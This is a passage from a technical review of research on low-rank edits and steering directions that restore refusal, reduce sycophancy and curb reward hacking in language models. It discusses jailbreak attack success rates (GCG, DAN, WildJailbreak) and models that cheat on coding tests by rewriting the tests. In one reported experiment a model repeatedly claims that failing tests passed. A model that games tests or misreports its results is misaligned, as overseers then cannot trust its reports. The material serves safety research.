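Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) show in *Turning the Spell Around* that the same kind of direction can strengthen refusal. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), needs no training. They calculate the direction much as the persona studies did, by subtracting the model's average activations on 50 harmless requests from those on 50 harmful ones, then scale the difference to length 1 to get the direction ŝ. They compare directions from different layers and keep the one that raises refusal most without noticeably changing the model's output on harmless requests.

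Steering would add ŝ to the activations every time the model runs. ROSI builds the addition into the weights instead. Suppose we want a matrix to output Wx + cŝ. The number c can't be a fixed constant, because a weight matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output. But c can be a weighted sum of the input's entries, bᵀx, and then

Wx + ŝ(bᵀx) = (W + ŝbᵀ)x

Adding to the output along ŝ is therefore the same as adding ŝbᵀ to the matrix. Every column of ŝbᵀ is a multiple of ŝ, so the change has rank 1. It has the same form as the product ab in a rank-1 LoRA adapter, except that the researchers calculate both vectors instead of training them. For b they use w̄, the average of the rows of W, times a strength α that they choose:

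W' = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

The product w̄ᵀx is the average of the numbers in Wx, so the size of the push depends on the average output. In the earlier 2×2 example, the average row is (0.5, −0.5). With ŝ = (0, 1) and α = 2, the new matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, −3), which changing only W's singular values could not produce. The input (1, 0) now gives (2, 0) instead of (2, −1), a push of 1 along ŝ. But (0, 1) gives (1, −3) instead of (1, −2), a push of the same size away from ŝ, and the output for (1, 1) doesn't change. ROSI is therefore only roughly equivalent to adding a fixed amount of ŝ, and whether it moves a real model toward refusal has to be tested.

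Abu Shairah's team edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Safety improved in all nine chat models they tested. These four include the largest gains and the largest side effects:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
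| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |

Most ability scores moved by about a point or less, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 2.2 to 4.4 points in four of the nine models. The paper calls the first column a refusal rate, but it was measured with a classifier that detects unsafe content, so evasive answers also count as refusals.

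The direction is easy to find. On Qwen2.5-3B, a direction found from one pair of prompts raised safe responses from 89.8% to 99.1%, nearly as high as one found from 50 pairs. A direction from the 32B version of Qwen2.5 protected the 14B version slightly better than the 14B version's own direction. The experiments had no control with random directions, so they don't show how much the choice of direction matters.

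ROSI also worked on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. The team calculated ŝ with an instruction in the prompt to refuse harmful requests, edited the weights, and then removed the instruction. Safe responses rose from 65.8% to 100% in the 8B Llama version and from 50% to 86% in the 3B Qwen version. When the team calculated ŝ without the instruction, three of the four models became less safe. Although the edited 8B model responded safely to every plain request, it still complied with 82.3% of the jailbreak prompts in a set called DAN, down from 90.3%.

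ROSI worked better when applied before ordinary fine-tuning than after it. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on a general instruction data set cut its safe responses from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterward raised them to only 85.5%, while applying it beforehand kept them at 98.6%.

### Borrowing the direction from the original model

A later method takes the refusal direction from the original chat model instead. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* and call it SPECTRA. If r₁ is the original model's refusal direction and W is a matrix in the fine-tuned model, the new matrix is

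W' = W + αr₁r₁ᵀΠW

Here Π is a projection that keeps the part of the output lying in the directions where harmful prompts produce the most output. Writing h for the old output Wx, the new output is

h' = h + α(r₁ᵀΠh)r₁

SPECTRA amplifies a refusal signal that is already present, so the size of its push depends on the output's existing component along r₁. A harmless request that produces little output along r₁ should therefore get little push. ROSI instead adds a refusal signal in proportion to an unrelated average.

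The change has rank 1 in each matrix and affects at most two matrices in one layer. In the two Gemma models, the listed strength for the MLP matrix is zero, so only one attention matrix changes. The projection Π, which the paper also calls low-rank, keeps between 51% and 76% of the possible directions. The update has rank 1 with or without Π, so the rank of Π is weak evidence of how simple refusal is.

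Chhabra's team tested five models that others had fine-tuned on specialist data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. GCG attacks add an optimized string of characters to the request.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | Harmful requests in the model's own field | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
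| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

The Llama models already refused all the plain harmful requests in a general test, so SPECTRA mainly made them harder to attack. For the finance version, besides the drop for GCG, the success rate of one other type of attack fell from 28% to zero, but two others worked exactly as often as before. Scores in each model's specialty changed by at most about three points. The largest loss on a general benchmark was five points on BoolQ, in the Gemma finance model.

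In the same comparison, ROSI raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.7 to 9.5 points, more than in most of Abu Shairah's own tests. The team tuned SPECTRA's strength and projection separately for each model but doesn't describe how it tuned the competing methods. It's also unclear what the projection contributes. On the medical Llama model, a version without it cut GCG's success rate to 4%, but the paper doesn't report how often that version refused harmless requests.

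Using the original model's refusal direction mattered more. In the medical Llama model, injecting the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction at the same layer left GCG's success rate at 25%. Fine-tuning had also weakened the refusal signal at this layer by roughly a quarter, almost entirely because the layer received a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than because its own weights changed. SPECTRA therefore compensates for the damage at a later layer than the ones where most of it arose.

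### Repair from a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restore refusal by ordinary fine-tuning on one example, a question about how to bypass system security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. They choose it from 256 candidates by looking for one that moves the damaged model back toward the original on harmful requests while changing the model little on its task.

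They first fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then trained each on the safe example for ten passes:

| Model | Attack success, original | After harmful training | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and after harmful training that included the repair question with a harmful answer. When the team mixed harmful examples into training on grade-school math, the repair left Llama's math score at 84.7% and lowered Qwen's from 80.3% to 80.2%. GPT-4.1 recovered fully, with attack success falling from 96.4% to zero. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so that result isn't strictly from a single example.

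All three open models ended up with fewer successful attacks than before the harmful training. They may have become more cautious in general, but the study didn't test them on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The content of the example also mattered. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, two general refusals reduced attack success from 95.2% to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues look at the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a small step changes the loss fastest. The gradient for each weight matrix is also a matrix, so it has an SVD. The 20 strongest channels of the safety gradient account for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. The team infers that the correction lies in a small subspace.

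A short example would produce a low-rank gradient whatever its topic, because the gradient for a matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token. An example with 50 tokens therefore gives a rank of at most 50. Gradients from equally short examples about cooking or grammar would show whether safety examples are unusual, but the reported figures cover only safety examples. Zhang's team also finds that the gradient from one example overlaps strongly with the average gradient over all 256 candidates (0.75 to 0.94 on a scale up to 1). This overlap is more informative than the low rank, but it rises automatically when the averaged gradient spans many directions.

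A more direct test keeps only the k strongest channels of the safety gradient and moves the weights along them. The main text reports that 20 channels are needed, while the appendix reports 50. These numbers aren't intrinsic dimensions in the sense used for random subspaces, because the channels come from the safety gradient itself. The result does support the claim that some small subspace contains a solution. Refusal doesn't fully recover if the step is smaller than about 0.8 on the team's scale, and above 1.2 the model starts rejecting harmless requests.

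The paper also proves that the number of training steps needn't grow with model size. The proof assumes that the loss has high curvature in only a few directions, so it isn't evidence that safety is low-dimensional.

### Safety patches with LoRA

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, use a larger set of examples and a restricted weight change. They train rank-8 LoRA adapters on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and call the result a safety patch. Here is how the patches compare with full fine-tuning on the same data:

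| Model | Version | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Math (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | LoRA patch | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | LoRA patch | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

The patches lowered benchmark scores somewhat more in other models. Mistral-7B lost 3.5 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-14B, which needed rank 16 for the best result, lost 3.8 points on math.

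Llama's score probably fell to 9.3% because the model refused to answer, not because it lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Mou's team noticed that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions. The team attributes LoRA's advantage to a separate safety subspace, nearly perpendicular to the strongest channels of the original matrices. Alternatively, the LoRA patches may simply have a weaker effect on the model, since they also stopped fewer attacks.

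*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) partly addresses this by comparing the models after every pass through the data. In three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. In the 14B model, where the researchers varied the rank, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and reasoning.

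Full fine-tuning on the same refusals produced changes with a rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most of the 14B model's layers, by a measure that gives little weight to weak channels. Much of that change evidently wasn't needed for refusal, so its rank is a poor guide to the rank that the behavior requires.

The two papers reach different conclusions about where LoRA helps. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that LoRA protects an existing ability best when that ability is high-dimensional, as they believe reasoning is. They report that LoRA loses its advantage on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the only kind Mou and colleagues used. The papers use different training data and tests of ability, either of which could explain the difference in their conclusions.

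### Few parameters, few examples and low rank

Papers on refusal often treat three kinds of economy as if they were one. They vary independently:

| Method | Safety data | Rank of the change | Numbers that training sets, for a 4096 × 4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSI | 50 pairs of prompts | 1 | None |
| SPECTRA | 320 prompts for the direction, more for the projection | 1 | None |
| One-example repair | 1 example, from 256 candidates | No limit | No limit |
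| LoRA patch | About 4,000 examples | 8 | 65,536 |

Training on one example can change every weight in the model, even though the question and refusal together contain only about 100 characters, or 800 bits. A rank-1 change can require thousands of numbers per matrix, such as the entries of ŝ and w̄ in ROSI, which aren't trained. Singular-value-only training adjusts few numbers but can produce a change of up to full rank, so success with one example or at rank 1 doesn't predict whether it could restore refusal.

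### Several directions that each control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence that refusal has more than one dimension, despite the success of rank-1 edits. They require a refusal direction to pass two tests: adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its behavior on harmless ones. Through training, they found directions that control refusal about as well as the difference between averages does, or better. Removing these directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores less, by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

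They also found families of directions that control refusal, and they call these families concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of several perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. If b₁ and b₂ are two of those perpendicular directions, then 3b₁ + b₂ also controls refusal, but b₁ − b₂ may not, because its parts can work against each other. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples shifted its cone, as Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) found in *RefusalGuard*, which proposes a defense against such fine-tuning.

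Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, since later layers may turn a change along b₁ into a change along b₂. Wollschläger's team therefore also looked for directions where removing one doesn't affect the others in this way. They found several, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than perpendicularity.

Refusing also involves recognizing that a request is harmful, but a model can do one without the other. According to Abu Shairah and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that models represent harmfulness independently of whether they refuse. The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests reflects both harmfulness and refusal, because a chat model both represents and answers these requests differently. In the 3B Dolphin model, however, the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily until the prompt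 told the model to refuse, although a plot of activations can hide a separation in dimensions it doesn't show.

Changing activations along one direction can be enough to change whether a model refuses, even if several directions are involved. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 3, where a and b are the strengths of its activations along two perpendicular directions. Harmful requests typically give (2, 2) and harmless ones (0.5, 0.5). Adding 2.5 along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing either component makes it answer harmful ones. The same is true for any mixture of the two directions with positive weights. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives one such mixture, (1.5, 1.5). A researcher who found any of these directions could easily mistake it for the only one.

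The second dimension matters for unusual requests. If a request produces activations of (0, 4), the model still refuses it after losing a. If a jailbreak pushes the activations to (0.5, −2), adding 2.5 along a raises the total only to 1, and the model complies. Something similar might explain why the edited 8B Dolphin model handled every plain harmful request safely but still complied with most of the DAN prompts.

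## Sycophancy and reward hacking

Nobody seems to have measured how small an adapter can be and still install sycophancy or reward hacking. Researchers have tested rank-1 weight edits for refusal on many models, and have run sweeps from rank 1 up to full fine-tuning for misaligned personas. The evidence on sycophancy and reward hacking is much thinner. It comes from larger weight changes or from single directions added to the activations during inference, and few of the experiments have a random control.

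### Training 3% of the neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2 by training only the MLP neurons most predictive of it. They chose the neurons in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a mixture of a few features out of many thousands, processes the inputs to the MLP in 9 or 11 selected layers.
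2. A linear classifier learns to tell sycophantic answers from other answers by these features.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the classifier's weights into a score for each coordinate of the MLP's input.
4. The team ranks the scores from all the layers together and keeps the largest ones, until they add up to 20% of the total. This selects 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.

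They then froze everything else and trained the model to answer prompts containing a false belief without going along with it.

The "neurons" here are coordinates of the MLP's input and output vectors, although the word usually means the hidden units inside the MLP. In the 2B model, each coordinate comes with 3 × 9,216 = 27,648 weights. Training 3.2% of the coordinates across nine layers therefore means training roughly 18 million weights, over a million times as many as TinyLoRA's 13 parameters.

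Three of the four benchmarks measure how often the model prefers the answer that matches the user's stated view:

| Version | Language technology | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, untrained | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| 2B, neurons chosen with the autoencoder | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| 2B, neurons chosen from raw activations | 50.3% | 54.0% | 86.4% |
| 9B, untrained | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% |
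| 9B, neurons chosen with the autoencoder | 83.4% | 60.8% | 86.1% |
| 9B, neurons chosen from raw activations | 79.9% | 69.6% | 92.2% |

Sycophancy rose in both models on politics, although the paper reports in its text that it fell on all three benchmarks. On the fourth benchmark, Syco-Bench, both models mirrored the user's position less but accepted delusional statements slightly more. The 2B model's scores near 50% could also come from choosing between two answers at random, and the paper reports no tests of general ability that could rule this out.

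The study has no control that trains an equal number of random neurons. The closest substitute is the version that chose neurons with a classifier on raw activations. The two classifiers put their largest weights on quite different neurons, yet the results are similar. A random 3% of neurons might have done about as well, so the experiment is weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

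Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, looks for a direction in weight space. The researchers who developed it first instruct a model to be sycophantic and collect its answers to simple questions, then do the same with the opposite instruction. They remove the instructions and fine-tune two copies of the model with LoRA, one on each set of answers. If θ₀ is the original model and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two copies, the direction and the steered model are

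w = θ₊ − θ₋

θ' = θ₀ + kw

A positive k makes the model more sycophantic, and a negative k makes it less so. Subtracting one fine-tune's changes from the other's removes whatever changes they share. If both add the same change s to the model's style, and one also adds a change a toward sycophancy while the other adds −a, then w = (s + a) − (s − a) = 2a.

The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering by persona vectors, using sycophancy tests further from the training data than those in earlier evaluations. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these tests. Weight steering generalized better, especially in changing what the answers claimed and not just their tone. The result was similar for a model fine-tuned on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested with suggestions that were always wrong. But persona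 vectors were the only form of activation steering in the main comparison, and the tests for side effects were narrow multiple-choice questions.

Once w is known, a single number, k, controls the behavior. This is little evidence about the behavior's dimension, as with the line from an original model to a fine-tuned one. The difference between two rank-r adapters can have a rank of up to 2r in every matrix. It is more informative that a direction found on simple questions still worked on rather different ones.

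### Is sycophancy one behavior?

The politics scores in the neuron experiment already suggest that sycophancy isn't a single behavior. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They define sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when the model can answer correctly. Genuine agreement is repeating a correct claim, and sycophantic praise is telling the user something like "You are brilliant." They calculated a direction for each behavior from average activations, as in the persona studies.

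In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions are almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine drops to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering also separates the behaviors. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the others by at most about 1 point. In an 8B Llama model, steering praise had a larger side effect of 7.9 points, compared with a main effect of 38.8 points.

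A single mechanism for agreeing could produce two nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose the activations have one coordinate for agreeing with the user and another for whether the user's claim is true. Sycophantic agreement then lies along (1, −1) and genuine agreement along (1, 1), which are perpendicular even though they share the same agreement component. In early layers that don't yet represent truth, both would be (1, 0), which would explain why the directions start out aligned and then separate.

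*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) supports the idea of a shared push. Its steering direction for sycophancy captured agreement in general, and the harm from steering depended on the prompt. When the user wrote casually, the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time, and steering reduced its agreement with correct but hard facts by only 3%. With neutral wording, the model agreed sycophantically only 5% of the time, but the same steering reduced correct agreement by 30%.

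The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are less clearly separate in their effects on giving way under pressure. Vennemeyer's team tested this with a user who pushes a false belief over several turns. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. All of these changes are small on a scale of five turns.

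People seem to perceive several kinds of sycophancy that occur together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds that uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement are three factors of one overall construct in human ratings of chatbot conversations. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) likewise treats praise and subtler validation as one tendency that varies mainly in how openly the model expresses it. Both papers are compatible with separate directions for different kinds of sycophancy, since traits can occur together without sharing a cause inside the model.

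A model free of every kind of sycophancy must lie in the solution set for each kind at once. The overlap of these sets is never larger than the smallest set, so a parameter count measured on flattery or on echoed opinions is at best a lower limit for sycophancy as a whole.

Sycophancy can be a reward hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical chat environment that partly rewards Qwen3-4B for being sycophantic. But most research on reward hacking uses coding tasks, where cheating is easier to count.

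### Single directions that change the rate of cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a direction without any examples of cheating. They had models write 1,774 short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, and subtracted the average activations on stories where the task goes well from those where it goes badly. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Without steering, it cheated 97% of the time. Here is what happened when they subtracted various directions, each at a quarter of the usual size of the activations:

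| Direction subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
| Random | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

The model still recognized that the tests were contradictory but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Doubling the dose ended the cheating, but only because the model's behavior got worse. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. On a second task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

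Each rate comes from a single task, and the steering doses are about ten times the rise that occurs naturally before a cheat. Other models responded differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no effect. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked on one benchmark but not on another, where the instructions didn't make clear whether the shortcut was forbidden.

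Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, trained a steering vector on 108 passages in which Qwen3.5-27B commits to a hack. Adding it at one layer lowered hacking from 27% to zero, while the share of honest problems solved went from 75% to 82%. They also tried capping, which intervenes only when an activation h goes too far along a direction v:

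h' = h − max(0, vᵀh − τ)v

Capping at the threshold τ lowered hacking to 3% or less. After the team adjusted the thresholds, directions from coding tasks also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language. Adding one direction made characters in the model's short stories lie more often, so the directions seem to capture something broader than reward hacking in code. However, the main comparison doesn't include a random vector, and a prompt listing principles against reward hacking did nearly as well, with a hacking rate of 2%.

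A random vector may be too easy a control. One researcher used directions to sort training updates into two adapters, so that one could later be discarded along with the hacking it had learned. Sorting with a direction for hacking cut the hacking rate from 32% to zero. A direction for vampires versus werewolves also cut it to zero, while a random direction cut it to 9%. Another model had written many of the hacks, so almost any meaningful direction could pick them out. Once the researcher fixed this, none of the directions built without labels classified hacks well.

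Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, ran a test similar to the uniqueness test described earlier, which blocks a direction and checks whether training still finds the behavior. They derived a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In models that could rewrite their own tests, this direction separated hacks from other attempts almost perfectly (97 on a scale where 50 is chance, against 51 to 57 for directions such as formality). They then removed it from the activations while the models generated their training attempts. Hacking after training fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in a 3B Llama model. Evidently, a direction can detect hacking very accurately even when models can still learn to hack without it.

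*HARVE* (2026) finds that vulnerability to hacking spans several directions in reward models, which score other models' answers. This finding concerns the reward model rather than the model that hacks it, but it is another reason not to assume a single direction.

### Hacking with restricted weight updates

Researchers often train reward hacking into models with LoRA, but at a fixed and fairly large adapter size. In one coding environment, 200 steps of reinforcement learning with rank-32 adapters raised Qwen3-4B's hacking rate from 0.09% to about 79%. The rate was about zero after the same training without the loophole. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses rank 128 for its larger models and full fine-tuning for the smaller ones. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares a hacking adapter with one trained on ordinary instructions. This controls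 well for the general effects of fine-tuning, but not for adapter size.

The closest thing to a rank sweep is a method for preventing hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct briefly on clean math data and applied the SVD to the resulting change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning on problems with a loophole, they kept only the part of each gradient G that lies along the K strongest output directions:

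G' = UΛUᵀG

U holds those K directions, and Λ weights them by their singular values, scaled to sum to 1. This is not singular-value-only training, because the singular vectors come from the change to the weights, not from the weights themselves, and the input side is unconstrained. Even at K = 1, training sets one number per input coordinate in every matrix.

| Training | True reward, best | After two passes through the data |
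|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.505 | 0.00 |
| K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.514 |
| K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.510 |

The unrestricted model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. With K = 1, the model did not reach that level in 400 steps, and with K = 5 or 10 it did not exploit the loophole until about step 200. Hacking may need directions that honest learning doesn't, or discarding most of the gradient may slow the discovery of any new strategy, whichever directions remain. The study, which its authors call preliminary, reports no comparison with random subspaces of the same rank, which would help distinguish these explanations.

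### The disposition and the exploit

To hack a reward, a model must know an exploit that works and be disposed to pursue the score by illegitimate means. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found two models with similar knowledge of exploits but very different dispositions to use them. The team fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%.

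Wu and Tang found that their models were disposed to cheat before they learned to do it successfully. The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, but mostly failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten steps, they went back to honest attempts, which received little reward. From about step 25, they returned to cheating, this time with tests that only printed a message and always passed.

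The disposition to exploit might need far fewer parameters because the model already has the ability. A one-line request to look for exploits raised Qwen's exploit rate from under 5% to about 35%. An adapter with the same effect would only have to make the model favor one existing way of working over another, and the same change would work for every exploit. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes reinforcement learning on math as selecting among abilities the model already has.

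If a model can't work out an exploit on its own, it has to learn it from training. Suppose a checker passes any program that contains a particular 20-character comment, with each character chosen at random from 64 symbols. The comment holds 120 bits. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained hold 208 bits, so they could store one such comment but not two. Each further exploit adds its own conditions.

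This is still a conjecture, and some evidence suggests that the disposition isn't always easy to install. EleutherAI's Qwen models learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to. The 79% hacking rate that Qwen3-4B reached with rank-32 adapters doesn't contradict this, because every problem had the same loophole and the model may have learned one trick instead of a general willingness to cheat. Shrinking the adapter to rank 1 wouldn't settle whether the disposition is easy to install unless the test also included exploits absent from training.

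## What ordinary post-training does to singular values and singular vectors

Ordinary post-training mostly rotates a model's singular vectors. Reinforcement learning barely changes the singular values, and where supervised fine-tuning changes them, it mostly multiplies all the values in a matrix by about the same factor. Singular-value-only training therefore relies on a kind of change that ordinary training hardly makes. It can still work, as SVF's gains on math show. Almost all the evidence comes from models trained for reasoning or instruction-following, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal, sycophancy, reward hacking and personas.

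### One factor for the whole matrix

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after post-training. Their main case is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models built from it. One is the developer's own instruction-tuned version. The other is DeepSeek's distilled version, made by SFT on long worked solutions from a much larger reasoning model.

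Each ratio here is a singular value of a matrix after training divided by the singular value of the same rank before training. In the instruction-tuned model, the average ratio is between 0.90 and 0.91 for all seven kinds of matrix, and it hardly varies between channels or layers. In a separately pre-trained model with the same architecture, the average ratios range from 0.63 to 0.73, and the ratio varies far more. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the average ratios are at least 0.995, so post-training barely changed the singular values.

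Uniform shrinkage of the singular values may have little to do with what a model learns. Many training runs use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. This shrinks all singular values by the same factor and does not change the singular vectors.

The distilled models have one striking exception. Their attention output matrices, which write the results of attention to the residual stream, grew by a factor of about 1.4. He and Cao treat this as a mark of reasoning models. But DeepSeek made all four of the distilled models in the comparison, and dividing the factor by √2 puts it in the same range as the other matrices:

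| Original model | Attention output factor | Divided by √2 | Factors of the other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.355 | 0.958 | 0.951–0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.380 | 0.976 | 0.974–0.985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.411 | 0.998 | 0.990–1.004 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.395 | 0.987 | 0.986–0.994 |

This looks more like a fixed multiplication by √2 somewhere in DeepSeek's process than something the models learned. Testing reasoning models from other developers would help settle the question.

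### Does rescaling act like temperature?

He and Cao argue that the scaling works like a temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more or less decisive, while the singular vectors carry the content. To test the first part, they gave the instruction-tuned model the original spectrum multiplied by 0.9. Its GSM8K score rose from 85.14% to 85.59%, but its score fell from 65.47% to 61.67% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, and from 30.44% to 25.99% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When they used the spectrum of the separately pre-trained model instead, the instruction-tuned model scored 0% on every test.

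The high GSM8K score is less informative than it looks. The tuned spectrum was already within about 1% of 0.9 times the original, so the swap removed only small deviations and left the rescaling in place. Using the other model's spectrum is a much larger change, because it shrinks the singular values by roughly a third and also alters their proportions. That could break a model regardless of where it stores what it learned in post-training.

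In the distilled 1.5B model, He and Cao rounded most factors up from about 0.97 to 1, and the attention output factor from 1.36 to 1.4. GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.5%, and the average answer shrank from 540 tokens to 427. They cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so accuracy may have risen because the model finished more of its answers. Still, small changes to the singular values seem able to affect how long a model reasons.

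The comparison with temperature works well for two of the seven kinds of matrix, the query and key matrices. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so scaling both matrices by α multiplies every score by α² (ignoring the bias terms that Qwen2.5 adds to both vectors). Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 for the same query. Softmax gives the first token 88% of the attention. With α = 0.9, the scores become 1.62 and 0, and the first token's share falls to 83%, as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 1.23.

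Scaling the attention output matrix instead changes how much attention adds to the residual stream. He and Cao suggest that a larger factor makes the model's predictions more concentrated, so the model is less likely to end its answer and therefore reasons for longer. Their length measurements, if anything, show the opposite. On both math tests, answers became shorter in the three Qwen-based models, where rounding raised the factor, and longer in the Llama-based one, where rounding lowered it. But these changes were small, and the other matrices changed too.

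### Why mismatched vectors break a model

He and Cao also found that the input and output directions turn together. If Q₁ = U_baseᵀU_post describes how the output directions turned and Q₂ = V_baseᵀV_post does the same for the input directions, the two are nearly equal. This gives their model of post-training, with a single rotation Q and a single factor α:

W_post ≈ (U_base Q)(αΣ_base)(V_base Q)ᵀ

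They then restored the original input directions in the attention matrices but kept the new output directions. The model produced nonsense and scored 0% on every test. When they rotated the original input directions by the rotation measured on the output side, GSM8K accuracy returned to 84.53%. They conclude that the rotation shared by the input and output directions encodes the core of what the model learned.

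The 0% doesn't support this conclusion, because the same operation can wreck a model whose weights have hardly changed. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn their singular vectors a long way. For example:

```
before:  | 1.01   0    |     after:  | 1.01   0.01 |
         | 0      1    |             | 0.01   1    |
```

Training changes the matrix by 1% in Frobenius norm, but it turns both the input and output directions by 32 degrees. Because they turn together, the effects nearly cancel and the matrix still does almost the same thing. If we restore only the old input directions, the new matrix rotates its inputs by about 32 degrees. It differs from the trained matrix by 55%, which is about 55 times the change we were trying to undo.

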